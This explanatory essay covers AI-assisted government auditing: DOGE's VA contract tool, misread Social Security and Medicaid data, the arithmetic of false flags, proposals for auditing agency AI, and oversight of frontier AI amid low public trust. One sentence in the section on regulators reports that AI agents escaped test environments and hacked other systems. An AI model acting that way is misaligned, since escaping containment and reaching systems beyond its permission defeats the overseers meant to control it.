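In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led at first by Elon Musk. In February he gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had at least 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, joined DOGE on 17 March. By the next day he had written an AI tool to sort the VA's contracts.

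ProPublica obtained the code and published an investigation that June. The tool gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and instructed it to label the contract "munchable" unless it directly supported patient care. The model had no information about which contracts the law required or how the VA worked, and it labelled part of the department's own contract procurement system munchable. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Those entries add up to over $34 billion, most of which may not have been real spending.

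The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research and another for tools to improve nursing care. It is hard to know how many more flagged contracts were cancelled. The VA reported nearly 600 cancellations in total, but ProPublica later reported that Democratic staff on a Senate committee had counted 655 and found significant errors in the VA's earlier lists.

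The VA responded that nobody had reviewed all its contracts before, and that several employees, including contracting experts, examined each one before the department cancelled it. Lavingia also said that people made the final decisions. He admitted that the code made mistakes and said he would "never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". Human review is a reasonable answer to a high error rate if reviewers have time and can reject the code's recommendations. In an earlier round of DOGE cuts, though, VA staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their response to 255 characters.

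Better models would fix some of these problems. The tool used models that were already old in March 2025, and current ones can read a whole contract and copy its value correctly. Somebody would still have to define which contracts are essential. The criterion "directly supporting patient care" leaves out the people who maintain doctors' equipment, so a model that applied it perfectly would still flag contracts that a hospital depends on.

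Lavingia also published the code, with Musk's approval, and contractors wrote to him to find out why they might lose their contracts. He called this transparency "a good thing". Outsiders could see exactly how the tool worked, but not who then decided which contracts to cancel.

### Dead pensioners and an $8 billion contract

DOGE's best-known claim concerned Social Security, the public pension system. In February 2025 Musk posted figures showing that its records contained millions of people over 100 who were not marked as dead, and suggested that this could be an enormous fraud. The records were wrong, but the Social Security Administration's inspector general had already reported on them in 2023. About 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier had no recorded date of death. Only about 44,000 of them, or 0.2%, were receiving payments, and some of those recipients were still alive.

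Almost all the flags correctly identified faulty records, but at least 99.8% were false positives if the audit was meant to find dead people collecting pensions. A reader who heard only that the government had millions of dead people on its books could easily conclude that those people were being paid.

DOGE also had to correct its own savings figures. In its first list of cancelled contracts, published in February 2025, the largest saving was $8 billion from an immigration contract that was worth $8 million. DOGE corrected the entry after journalists found the mistake. Publishing the list made it possible to catch the error, which is a point in favour of publishing it, but DOGE had already announced the inflated savings by then.

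Social media users also exaggerated on DOGE's behalf, claiming that a "DOGE subcommittee" had discovered $2.7 trillion in improper health payments to people overseas. Ahmed (2025), in *DOGE subcommittee didn’t ‘discover’ $2.7 trillion in improper federal payments*, traced the figure to a report that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's nonpartisan auditor, had published the year before. The figure covered many programmes over two decades, and the causes of the improper payments ranged from paperwork problems to fraud. Audit findings that few people read when they are published can still cause a scandal later.

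It is hard to tell from polls whether any of this changed trust in government. When a new president takes office, his supporters usually come to trust the government more and his opponents less. DOGE began on the day Trump returned to the White House, so comparing surveys from before and after would mix its effect with that of the change of president. Someone who welcomed the cuts might also trust the president more and the civil service less, which a single question about "the government" would miss.

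### An open file of Medicaid payments

On 13 February 2026 DOGE's team at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published seven years of Medicaid payment data. Medicaid is the health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, which states run with federal money. Each of the file's more than 227 million rows gave the number of claims, the number of patients and the amount paid for one provider, type of service and month. According to Axios' *Musk declares victory with Medicaid data release* (2026), Musk wrote that fraud was now "easy to identify".

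HFMA's *DOGE releases (then removes) Medicaid billing data to expand fraud oversight* (2026) reports that the department had taken the file offline by 4 March for unspecified "improvements". The removal was temporary, unlike the permanent retreat of China's courts. In April the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicaid at the federal level, listed the file in its *Notice of Public Data Asset Release* (2026) among seven sets of payment data that the public could use to help find fraud. By June the file was back in the catalogue on HHS's *Open Data Platform* (2026). A further notice in July, summarised in Rural Health Information Hub's *Notice of Public Data Asset Release* (2026), announced data on drug spending and provider enrolment.

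The first file was easy to misread. Guyer, Herring and Nolan calculate in *Before You Cry 'Fraud'* that it left out almost 80% of Medicaid spending, including inpatient hospital care. DOGE used the file to make a chart in which personal care, such as help with washing and dressing, looked like Medicaid's largest expense, though it was actually about 2.5% of spending in 2023. *What Newly Released Medicaid Data Do and Don't Tell Us* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, adds that 10 of the 20 largest "providers" were state or local government agencies, and that the file has no diagnoses, so nobody can use it to judge whether a patient needed a treatment.

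Even so, the release was valuable to outsiders. Researchers had previously needed special permission to use Medicaid claims, and could not see what the private insurers that handle most of the spending had paid. DOGE also reasonably argued that the data could have revealed fraud in Minnesota's autism services earlier. Payments there rose from about $1 million in 2017 to $343 million in 2024, and a search for sudden increases would have found that immediately. It would also have found many increases unrelated to fraud. WUSF's *Trump says there's 'rampant' fraud in home care spending* (2026) reports that home care spending more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, but Guyer and colleagues point out that such growth can mean a state has succeeded in moving people out of nursing homes.

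### What people found in it

The day after the release, Josh (2026) used the coding program Claude Code to examine $1.09 trillion of spending for *Medicaid Fraud Signal Analysis*, one of the first AI analyses of the data. Josh warned that unusual billing was not proof of fraud.

The software company DoltHub (2026) went further and had an AI agent investigate the providers it had flagged. The agent scored providers on five warning signs, such as a very high payment per claim or millions of dollars billed under only a few codes. It then searched public records on the ten highest-scoring providers. It judged four to be false or likely false positives, four suspicious or a real risk, and two borderline. Two of the false positives supplied haemophilia drugs, one of which costs at least $450,000 per patient per year, and a third was a county psychiatric hospital.

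This is a small, self-graded test, and no investigator has confirmed the suspicious cases. The agent may also have misread one of its strongest cases. It found that a group-home company's average payment of $11,602 per claim was about 40 times the maximum daily rate of $288, but a claim can cover many days. The agent also seems to have added up monthly patient counts, in which case the company's 3,236 "beneficiaries" over 65 months would be about 50 people at a time. On that reading, the company received about $29,200 per resident per month, or $970 a day. That is still more than three times the listed rate and may deserve an explanation, but it is far less than 40 times. DoltHub's post named all ten providers, including the four that the agent had largely cleared.

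RealClearInvestigations' *Citizen Sleuths Spotlight Red Flags Galore in Government Spending* (2026) describes several other searchers, who used maps and social media. The publication sent a reporter to addresses that one of them had mapped in New Orleans. The reporter visited about six providers and found only two open at the listed address. Another analyst, Jennica Pounds, drew attention to nearly $4 billion in claims from a Brooklyn postcode with about 30,000 residents. New York officials said that companies there handle billing for many other providers, so the money did not all go to one place. Pounds agreed that the figures were not by themselves a sign of fraud.

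RealClearInvestigations found no clear evidence of lawbreaking but thought oversight looked lax. Michael Cannon of the libertarian Cato Institute blamed Congress for making the programmes "effectively giant ATMs". The supporters' strongest argument is that officials have limited staff and may have little reason to look for embarrassing problems, so a crowd of outsiders with AI can find leads that they missed. Such leads can be useful even if most come to nothing, provided that someone with the power to investigate checks them before they become accusations.

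Medicare, the federal programme for older people, already works roughly this way. Its analysts use unusual billing patterns to decide whom to investigate. GAO reports Medicare's own estimate that action against suspect providers prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, two-thirds of it by removing providers' right to bill. This estimate is hard to check because the payments never happened, but it shows that flags can save a lot of money even if nobody publishes them.

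### How many flags are false

Suppose an institution makes 1,000,000 decisions and 2% of them, 20,000, are wrong. An AI system catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the sound decisions. It will produce 18,000 true flags and 9,800 false ones. About 35% of its flags will be false, despite the low error rate on sound decisions, because sound decisions outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1.

If the system stays the same, the share of false flags depends on how often the institution errs:

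| Decisions that are wrong | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 85% |

A flag from an AI audit deserves less belief when the institution does its job well. Software that worked well on a corrupt ministry could produce mostly false accusations when used to audit a very careful court. MACPAC's *Medicaid Program Integrity* (2026), a brief from the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, notes that most health care providers don't commit fraud, so flags against them need the same caution.

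A person who checked 1,000 of the million decisions by hand would find about 20 errors, probably between 11 and 29. At the same failure rate, the AI system finds 18,000, enough for a newspaper to report one a day for 49 years.

For estimating the failure rate, the hand check is actually better than a simple count of flags. The AI system flags 27,800 decisions, which looks like an error rate of 2.8%. To get back to the truth, the auditors have to correct for both kinds of mistake:

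error rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of errors caught − false positive rate)

Here that is (0.0278 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 2%. The formula works only if the auditors know how often their system is wrong, and they often don't. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026) points out that confirmed cases of health care fraud are rare, take a long time to arrive and depend on whom the authorities chose to pursue. A system tested against those cases may look accurate only because it has learned to flag the same people the authorities pursued.

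The auditors can find out more cheaply how far to trust the list by thoroughly investigating 400 of the 27,800 flags, chosen at random, and publishing the result. If 35% of the sample turn out to be false, the share for the whole list is probably between 30% and 40%. The public would then know roughly how many real errors the list contains, but not which of the other flags are false, so the auditors should not publish names based on the sample.

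Some flags need much less checking than others. MACPAC describes a company that regularly billed for more than 100 hours of one doctor's work in a single day. That is impossible unless the record has a typing error or the billing code means something unusual, whereas a high payment per patient is only uncommon. Readers would understand an audit's findings better if it separated impossible claims from uncommon ones instead of giving a single fraud score.

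### When the auditor has an interest in the result

An auditor who sets a low threshold for the system to flag records catches more errors but accuses more innocent people. In an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, a critic predicted that DOGE would worry more about missing fraud than about making false accusations, because Musk had already announced that a trillion dollars could be saved.

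Suppose a hostile auditor lowers the threshold in the example until the system catches 99% of errors but wrongly flags 20% of sound decisions. The system now raises 19,800 true flags and 196,000 false ones, so the chance that a flag is right falls from 65% to about 9%. Both auditors can still truthfully say "AI flagged this decision". Without the error rates, readers have to guess how careful the auditor was, and they can reasonably assume less care if the auditor wanted to find errors.

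The Trump administration's inquiry into New York shows how badly a motivated audit can go wrong without any AI error. In March 2026 Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, announced that about 5 million New Yorkers had received personal care through Medicaid in the previous year, nearly three-quarters of enrollees. The real number was about 450,000. The following month, CMS admitted to the Associated Press that it had misunderstood how the state used billing codes. Michael Kinnucan, a policy analyst whose work had drawn attention to the mistake, said a phone call could have cleared it up (Swenson 2026, *‘It’s really slapdash’*).

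CMS continued the inquiry, citing New York's high spending per patient and other concerns, some of which may be justified. But people who saw Oz's video and missed the correction would think Medicaid in New York far more wasteful than the evidence suggested, while those who saw the correction had good reason to doubt CMS. A false accusation can therefore reduce trust in both the accuser and the accused, and mass AI auditing by government agencies would create many more chances for that to happen.

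Critics also objected to the choice of targets. The administration opened similar inquiries in at least four other states, most of them led by Democrats, though they included Florida. Armour (2026) reports in *Republicans shift to healthcare fraud as costs dominate voter fears* that Democrats called the campaign politically motivated and its data flawed. A New York health official made the same charge against Pounds.

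An auditor with a partisan motive can still report true findings, and New York's officials did not dispute Pounds's numbers. The auditor's politics hardly matter when the finding is a forged invoice that anyone can inspect. They matter much more when readers draw conclusions from which institutions appear in the findings. If agencies in two states each get 2% of their decisions wrong, an auditor who dislikes one state's governor could check only that state, confirm 18,000 errors and publish them all. Every finding would be true, but voters would be wrong to conclude that the other state is better run.

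A partisan auditor's findings deserve extra weight when they favor the other party. If DOGE had searched a Democratic state's accounts for months and reported them sound, its report would have been more convincing than the same verdict from the state's own auditor.

Checking every institution with the same system and the same threshold would remove much of the problem of selective targeting. If there isn't enough money to investigate every flag, the auditor could draw lots in public to decide where to start, as Brazil did with its municipalities. It could also publish how many records it checked, how many it flagged and how many flags it confirmed at each institution, including those where it found almost nothing.

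## Two arguments about what AI does to institutions

Government agencies use AI both to do their own work and to check other people's. American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses in their latest inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could make government much easier for outsiders to check. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that AI will wreck the institutions democracy depends on. Both arguments bear on what an audit would find and whether an agency could cope with the findings, though neither is mainly about publishing failures.

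### Why government became hard to check

In 1887 Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railways, which had become too complicated for judges and legislators. The experts understood the industry, but outsiders could not easily tell whether their decisions were right. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap" and also finds it in the mass programmes of the 1930s and in later environmental regulation. Courts mostly coped by checking whether the agency had followed procedure by keeping a record, giving reasons and answering objections. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during one technical pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

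The procedures then piled up until they were themselves hard to follow. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to revise one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 public comments, and it published a 200-page explanation. A record like that is manageable for companies with lawyers but not for most of the public.

Caputo thinks the Supreme Court has noticed the problem and chosen the wrong remedy. Judges now interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, and a June 2026 ruling lets the president fire the heads of independent agencies. Both changes make it clearer who is responsible. But a question about air pollution is just as technical when a judge decides it, and the judge knows less about it than the agency does.

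AI could help because it can read the complicated material. Caputo suggests a chatbot that explains a proposed rule and cites the documents behind it, and letters to rejected disability claimants that specify the missing evidence. Congressional staff could use AI to see how an agency's cost estimate would change under different assumptions. Caputo expects AI to help most with routine decisions made in large numbers. AI should not settle choices about values, such as how to weigh privacy against security, because it could make a political decision look like a technical one.

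It is less certain that easier understanding would produce more legitimacy. Caputo says people accept bad news more readily when they understand the reasons, which fits Tyler's account of fair procedure. But the Dutch and Korean students did not trust government more after reading a full account of how officials made a decision. An explanation of your own case may work better than an account of a policy, though those experiments did not test this. The agency would also run the chatbot that explains its proposals. Caputo recognises that this risks propaganda and wants an independent body to check samples of the chatbot's answers.

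### A dossier on every system

If AI helps to make a decision, the usual written record may not reveal much about how. Caputo therefore proposes a "Model and System Dossier", which an agency would add to the record whenever it relied on a new AI system to write rules or decide cases. It would cover:

- what the system does, and whether a person reviews its output;
- where its data came from;
- how accurate it is, including for different groups of people;
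- how testers tried to make it fail, and what they found;
- how the agency will notice if it gets worse;
- what anyone can reconstruct about the reasons for a single decision;
- every change to the system, with the reason;
- which officials are responsible for it;
- what the supplier's contract allows outsiders to inspect.

A mail-sorting program would need a short dossier and a system that recommends refusing benefits a long one.

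Some updates would also require public notice. Suppose a model for disability claims used to rely on people's work history and now relies on medical evidence. It might approve the same share of claims as before, but claimants would need to argue their cases differently. Caputo would make the agency announce such a change and explain its likely effect. If the update in practice altered the agency's rule, the agency would have to follow the normal process for amending it.

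A dossier would be a form of self-exposure, and it might soften the effect of later exposure by others. People who already know that a system gets 2% of cases wrong have less reason to be disappointed when an outside audit finds 20,000 errors in a million decisions.

### Deferring to the audit

Caputo's standard for judges is "deference to audit". If an agency had compiled the dossier, tested and monitored its system, and obtained independent verification, a court would presume the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not by arguing that AI in general is untrustworthy. An agency that skipped the audit would face a more sceptical court. The auditors could come from the agency itself, its inspector general and GAO, and a central office could review the most important systems.

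An obvious objection is that this is yet more procedure. Caputo replies that checking AI should become cheaper relative to the work it does, because agencies can reuse an audit once somebody has designed it. A rough formula shows how much depends on that:

total cost = (*k* × *F*) + (*N* × *m*)

Here *k* is the number of audit designs needed, *F* is the cost of each design, *N* is the number of decisions and *m* is the cost of checking each decision. Suppose an agency has ten AI systems that together make 10 million decisions a year, a design costs $2 million, and each check costs 10 cents. If one design serves all ten systems, the total is $3 million. If each system needs its own design, and a new one after each of four updates a year, the total is $101 million. Caputo accepts that if audit costs rise in step with complexity, the dossier is just another layer of paperwork and the proposal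 fails. Nobody has yet run the scheme, so we don't know whether they would.

A good audit can also test the wrong thing. For example, it could measure how consistently the VA's contract tool applied its criterion when the criterion itself was flawed. Caputo would require agencies to record how they made value-laden choices like that one, so that challengers could at least contest them. But a judge told that the system passed its audit may not look much further.

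### Canada's register

Canada already publishes something like a very short dossier. In November 2025 its federal government released a register of 409 AI systems in 42 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues read every entry for *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) and concluded that it offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see that a system exists but learn little that would help them challenge it.

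About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and many do ordinary tasks such as translating or searching documents. The entries describe what a system can do, who built it and how much time it should save. They rarely explain how staff learn to use it or what happens when it is wrong, and about a quarter do not specify what data the system uses.

These gaps matter most for the systems that affect people directly. The border agency's SSAName3 flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost nothing about how officers review a flag. A traveller who was stopped could learn from the entry that the software exists, but not whether an officer had to act on the flag. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a well-known tool for processing visa applications, in the register, though it may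 appear under another name.

The register is still useful because someone who knows a system's name can ask for documents about it. A translation tool also hardly needs a long public file. On paper, Canada has a stricter requirement that agencies automating decisions assess the impact and publish the result. But Das and colleagues cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment. Caputo's dossier could be just as rare in practice unless courts enforced it, which is why Caputo ties it to judicial review.

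Das and colleagues warn that disclosure of this kind may erode public trust over time. They studied only the text of the register, so they have no evidence on whether trust erodes or how well the systems work. Deciding what counts as a silence also took a good deal of judgement. A firmer conclusion for mass AI auditing is that an auditor could read all 409 entries in minutes and find plenty of omissions but hardly any failures, because the entries do not contain the decisions.

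### AI as a "death sentence"

Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" broadly, to mean the shared norms and values that govern a field of human activity, such as medicine or education, rather than only regulators and courts. A hospital is an organization whose staff learn how a doctor ought to behave from the institution of medicine. On this view, people accept a doctor's or judge's authority partly because they recognise the role and its rules.

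Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". The law professor Paul Horwitz, reviewing their paper for Jotwell, sets out its three charges against AI. The first is that AI erodes expertise, because people who hand their thinking to a machine stop learning the work from one another. The second is that it "short-circuits" decisions by removing the moments when someone might stop, object or change course. The third is that it isolates people, who get used to software that adapts to them and lose patience with colleagues, rules and institutions that don't.

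They apply this to the rule of law, universities, the press and civic life. A court has to give reasons that a person can answer for, so even a correct ruling would weaken the court if AI produced it. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, notes that AI is working as intended in most of the cases they describe, so the harm does not require misuse.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, published a reply that he drafted with help from the chatbot Claude. He argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with an ideal of how universities and courts should work, when they should compare it with the alternatives people actually have. Somebody who cannot afford a lawyer, for example, has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help.

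Horwitz likes the paper more but doubts that AI started the problem. He argues that respect for roles and hierarchy was already weakening, and cites the *New York Times* reporters who helped force out the editor of the separate opinion pages in 2020. AI may be speeding up a decline that has other causes. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper highly but thinks its criticism applies to today's generative AI, not to every possible kind.

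Perlman's objection seems right about many uses, such as legal advice for people who would otherwise have none. It is less convincing as a reply to the whole argument, because a tool can help each person who uses it and still leave a profession with fewer people who know how to do the work. But "death sentence" is a much stronger claim, and it would need evidence that institutions that adopt AI lose expertise or legitimacy faster than those that do not.

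Their remedy also depends on the institutions they think AI is destroying. Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) quotes their closing warning that institutions will dissolve without rules to limit AI's spread. Legislatures would have to write those rules, and regulators and courts would have to enforce them. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed a smaller step, building tools for a specific institution instead of using general-purpose AI everywhere.

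### From AI inside an agency to exposure of it

Hartzog and Silbey worry about institutions that use AI, not about outsiders who use it to find an institution's mistakes. Even if a court banned AI internally, outsiders could still use it to audit every ruling. Hartzog and Silbey's argument is therefore not evidence that exposure destroys legitimacy, though parts of it help explain how an agency might respond to an audit.

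Expertise is the clearest case, because telling a real error from a false positive often takes a person who knows the files. New York's Medicaid figures looked outrageous until people who understood the state's billing codes explained them. If an agency replaces those people with software, false accusations may go uncorrected for longer. The agency may also make more real mistakes, since a junior official who says "this looks wrong" can stop an error before it reaches anyone outside.

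Being able to give reasons also matters after a mistake. An agency that cannot say why its system refused thousands of people would struggle to publish an explanation and apology like the Dutch financial regulator's.

Caputo would answer that human officials are no better. People often cannot report accurately why they decided something, and a claims examiner's written reasons may have little to do with the real ones. Investigators can at least rerun an AI system on the same case and see what changes the result. Correcting the system also corrects every later case, whereas correcting one biased examiner among thousands barely helps. Which argument is better depends on whether reasons matter because they are accurate, which favors Caputo, or because a person has to take responsibility for them, which favors Hartzog and Silbey.

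Replacing many examiners with one system has mixed effects on the exposure of failures. A flaw in the system could cause a scandal with a million victims, whereas human examiners would have made scattered errors that few people noticed. But the agency could fix the flaw much faster than it could correct the errors of many examiners, and could show that it had fixed it.

### When an agency is trusted but cannot keep up

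An agency can also fail without losing anyone's trust, if more work arrives than it can handle. Ray (2026) models this mathematically in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*. In the model, scientists can review one another's grant proposals as usual, refuse to review, submit extra proposals, or both refuse and submit extra. Members of the public can accept AI reviewing, reject it, or go to court. Both groups tend to copy whatever seems to be working for others. The funding agency responds by using more AI and paying reviewers more, within a budget.

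The amount of AI the agency needs is:

(*r* + 1.5*p*) / *β*

where *r* is the share of scientists who refuse to review, *p* is the share who submit extra proposals, and *β* is how much reviewing AI would do at full use, compared with all the human reviewers together. In the main run, nobody ends up refusing and everybody submits more, so *r* = 0 and *p* = 1. With *β* at 0.7, the agency needs an AI level of 2.14, but the model caps it at 0.85. The agency can then do 1 + (0.85 × 0.7), or about 1.6 units of work, while 2.5 units arrive.

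| Scenario | Final legitimacy (0 to 1) | Work arriving | Work the agency can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Public acceptance restores AI's legitimacy about twice as fast | 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Funding is more politicized and refusing costs scientists less | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

In the second scenario, the public fully accepts an agency that is just as overloaded as before. Conversely, AI that is productive enough could clear the backlog, but this would not by itself restore legitimacy.

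Some of this separation is built into Ray's model, because legitimacy does not appear in the formula for the work the agency needs AI to do. Ray therefore also tried versions in which low legitimacy cut the agency's budget or its use of AI, and in which backlogs damaged legitimacy. The two could still fail separately. This makes the result more robust, but it is still theoretical. Ray did not fit the numbers to any real agency, and the model treats the quality of AI reviewing as a single number.

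It also doesn't show how likely each outcome is. Ray calls an agency that keeps working after losing all its legitimacy a "zombie". This outcome appeared in about one run in six with one way of simulating chance, but in none of 100 runs with another.

Ray's most useful result for other agencies is that the agency was equally overloaded whether the extra proposals were treated as protest, ordinary opportunism or a mixture. People who simply find it easier to write with AI could therefore do as much damage as people who want to punish the agency.

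### Cheap letters and expensive answers

Something like this has begun in research funding. Ray reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now limits each lead researcher to six applications a year because AI had made it possible to submit so many. NIH also bans AI from its peer review, so it cannot use the model's main remedy. The cap is evidence that NIH is under pressure, but not that it is collapsing. Grant applicants also have a stronger reason to write than most people who complain to a regulator.

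Caputo says that AI-generated text is already flooding into public comments on proposed rules. But the source is a January 2023 article whose title is only a question about whether ChatGPT will break the comment process. The 700,000 comments on air quality show that agencies can face huge volumes anyway. Many comments in such campaigns are identical form letters, which staff can group together, but AI can word each comment differently and give it a separate technical objection. Agencies must respond to significant objections.

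Mass AI auditing could create the same problem. In the earlier example, an AI system flagged 27,800 of an institution's million decisions, and 35% of the flags were false. Suppose AI writes a complaint about each flagged decision, and an official needs two hours to investigate each complaint. The investigations would take 55,600 hours, or a year's work for about 33 people, and more than a third of that time would go to decisions that were right. The institution would face this workload even if no newspaper mentioned the audit and the institution's poll ratings didn't change.

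Even a modest excess of complaints creates a backlog if it lasts. An agency that can answer 1,200 complaints a month but receives 1,500 will be 3,600 behind after a year. That is three months' work, and people with genuine grievances wait in the same queue as everyone else.

Caps are harder to apply to complaints than to grant applications, because a person can write under several names and someone whom an agency has wronged ten times should be able to complain ten times. Caputo suggests checking that commenters are real people and using AI to group comments by the issue they raise. That should save a lot of time, but extra capacity does not settle whether the public will accept a machine reading its letters, which is a question of legitimacy.

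Companies could exploit the same weakness. According to Caputo, well-funded challengers already bury agencies in studies and objections so that they can sue over any that go unanswered. AI would make this cheaper for a company that wanted to delay a rule about its own models. An agency overloaded with AI-written requests might also start refusing requests in bulk, as French courts already can, and so close off records that AI audits need.

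## Regulating AI when the public distrusts government

An agency's powers come from statute, so it does not immediately lose them when it loses the public's trust. Whether distrust would weaken oversight of frontier AI depends on what each overseer can do without public goodwill.

### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end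 of the year, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, so judges may have to decide how far the Commission's powers extend.

Voters do not elect the European Commission directly. It needs EU governments and the European Parliament to keep the law in force and fund the staff who apply it, and judges to uphold its fines.

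The United States has no comparable federal law. Instead, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (December 2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September. A company that broke them would risk embarrassment and the president's anger but not a fine, so the accord depends heavily on people outside the companies continuing to care about it.

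It also has a problem of authority. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good procedure can make a private company's rules less arbitrary but does not justify the company making them. Abiri's example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts much as a court would. The board may improve those decisions, but the public never authorised Meta to govern speech. An auditor hired by an AI company could likewise be rigorous and still lack public authorisation. So even if Americans stopped trusting their government to make rules for AI, they would not necessarily accept the companies' rules instead.

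*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None is law, so all three first need enough public support to win the votes to pass.

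Courts can already make AI companies pay for past harm. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. Courts would also hear companies' challenges to any new regulator. American judges no longer defer to agencies on what a statute means, so the regulator would have to persuade them that its reading of the law is right. Courts also rely on the losing side to obey their rulings, and on the executive to enforce them if it doesn't.

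### Why a few companies are different from millions of taxpayers

Much of the argument that governments need legitimacy concerns rules that bind millions of people. Tyler's point that governments need less surveillance when people accept the rules matters less for frontier AI, because a government could afford to put inspectors in six companies.

These companies also have lawyers who can work out whether disobedience pays. Leaving reputation aside, a company saves money by obeying a rule if:

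*C* < *p* × *F*

Here *C* is the cost of obeying, *F* is the fine, and *p* is the chance that the regulator discovers the breach, imposes the fine and wins in court. If obeying costs €300 million and the fine is €1.8 billion, obeying is cheaper on average when *p* is above one in six.

Public opinion can indirectly change the expected fine by changing *p*. Voters who distrust a regulator may elect politicians who cut its budget, and judges may be harder to persuade if the agency has a record of mistakes. If *p* fell from 25% to 12%, the expected fine would drop from €450 million to €216 million, and breaking the rule would become cheaper than following it. Because all the companies face similar sums, a gradual loss of support could have no visible effect for years and then lead many of them to break the rule at around the same time.

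A regulator still partly depends on companies accepting its authority to get information from them. Only the company knows what its unreleased models have done, and an inspector cannot read every log. A company that regards the regulator as hostile or incompetent could answer the regulator's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing.

### How many people trust their government

In a spring 2026 survey, 27% of Americans said they trusted the federal government, down from 33% a year earlier and 40% in 2022. The figures come from *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* (2026) by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service. The United States did not take part in the latest OECD survey, but the Partnership asked the same question, and 27% would have put the country 31st out of 39, level with Latvia. Switzerland came first with 62%. Most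 interviews in the other countries took place several months earlier, so the ranking is approximate.

Measured trust in government depends heavily on how the question is worded. Shin's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* (2026) reports that about 17% of Americans say they trust the government to do what is right most or all of the time. Trust also varies by agency. The Liberal Patriot's *How Can Government Serve the People When So Few Trust It?* (2026) cites YouGov data in which most Americans called only two federal agencies trustworthy, the National Park Service (57%) and NASA (52%). A new AI regulator would have no record of its own, and it is hard to predict whether people would view it more like NASA or the federal government as a whole.

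Perceptions of corruption are even worse. Gallup's *Record-High 89% in U.S. Say Government Corruption Widespread* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who see widespread corruption in government rose 10 points in a year to 89%, after staying between 72% and 79% since 2010. The median for OECD countries was 59% in 2025. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August, three in four Americans thought corruption influenced federal decisions a great deal or quite a bit. Ipsos (2026) adds that majorities said examples of it made them angry.

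Democrats account for most of the change in Gallup's figures. In 2024, with a Democratic president, 57% of them called government corruption widespread. The share rose to 76% in 2025, after Trump took office, and to 91% in 2026. Among Republicans, the share was 87% in 2024 and 83% in 2026. The timing suggests that much of the rise among Democrats was a response to who held power, though particular revelations may also have contributed. This matters for the bills in Congress because a regulator inside the Commerce Department would answer to the president. Each party's trust in it could shift with every new administration, however the regulator itself behaved.

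An AI regulator would sometimes have to warn people about a dangerous model, but AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of American adults trust information from government agencies. Such a warning would probably be more effective if it included evidence that outsiders could check.

Elsewhere, trust in national governments was stable on average between 2023 and 2025, according to the OECD, and majorities trusted theirs in eight countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea. But an AI regulator's job includes resisting companies that want policies good for their industry and harmful to society, and only 32% of people across the OECD thought their government would be likely to refuse a corporation that wanted such a policy.

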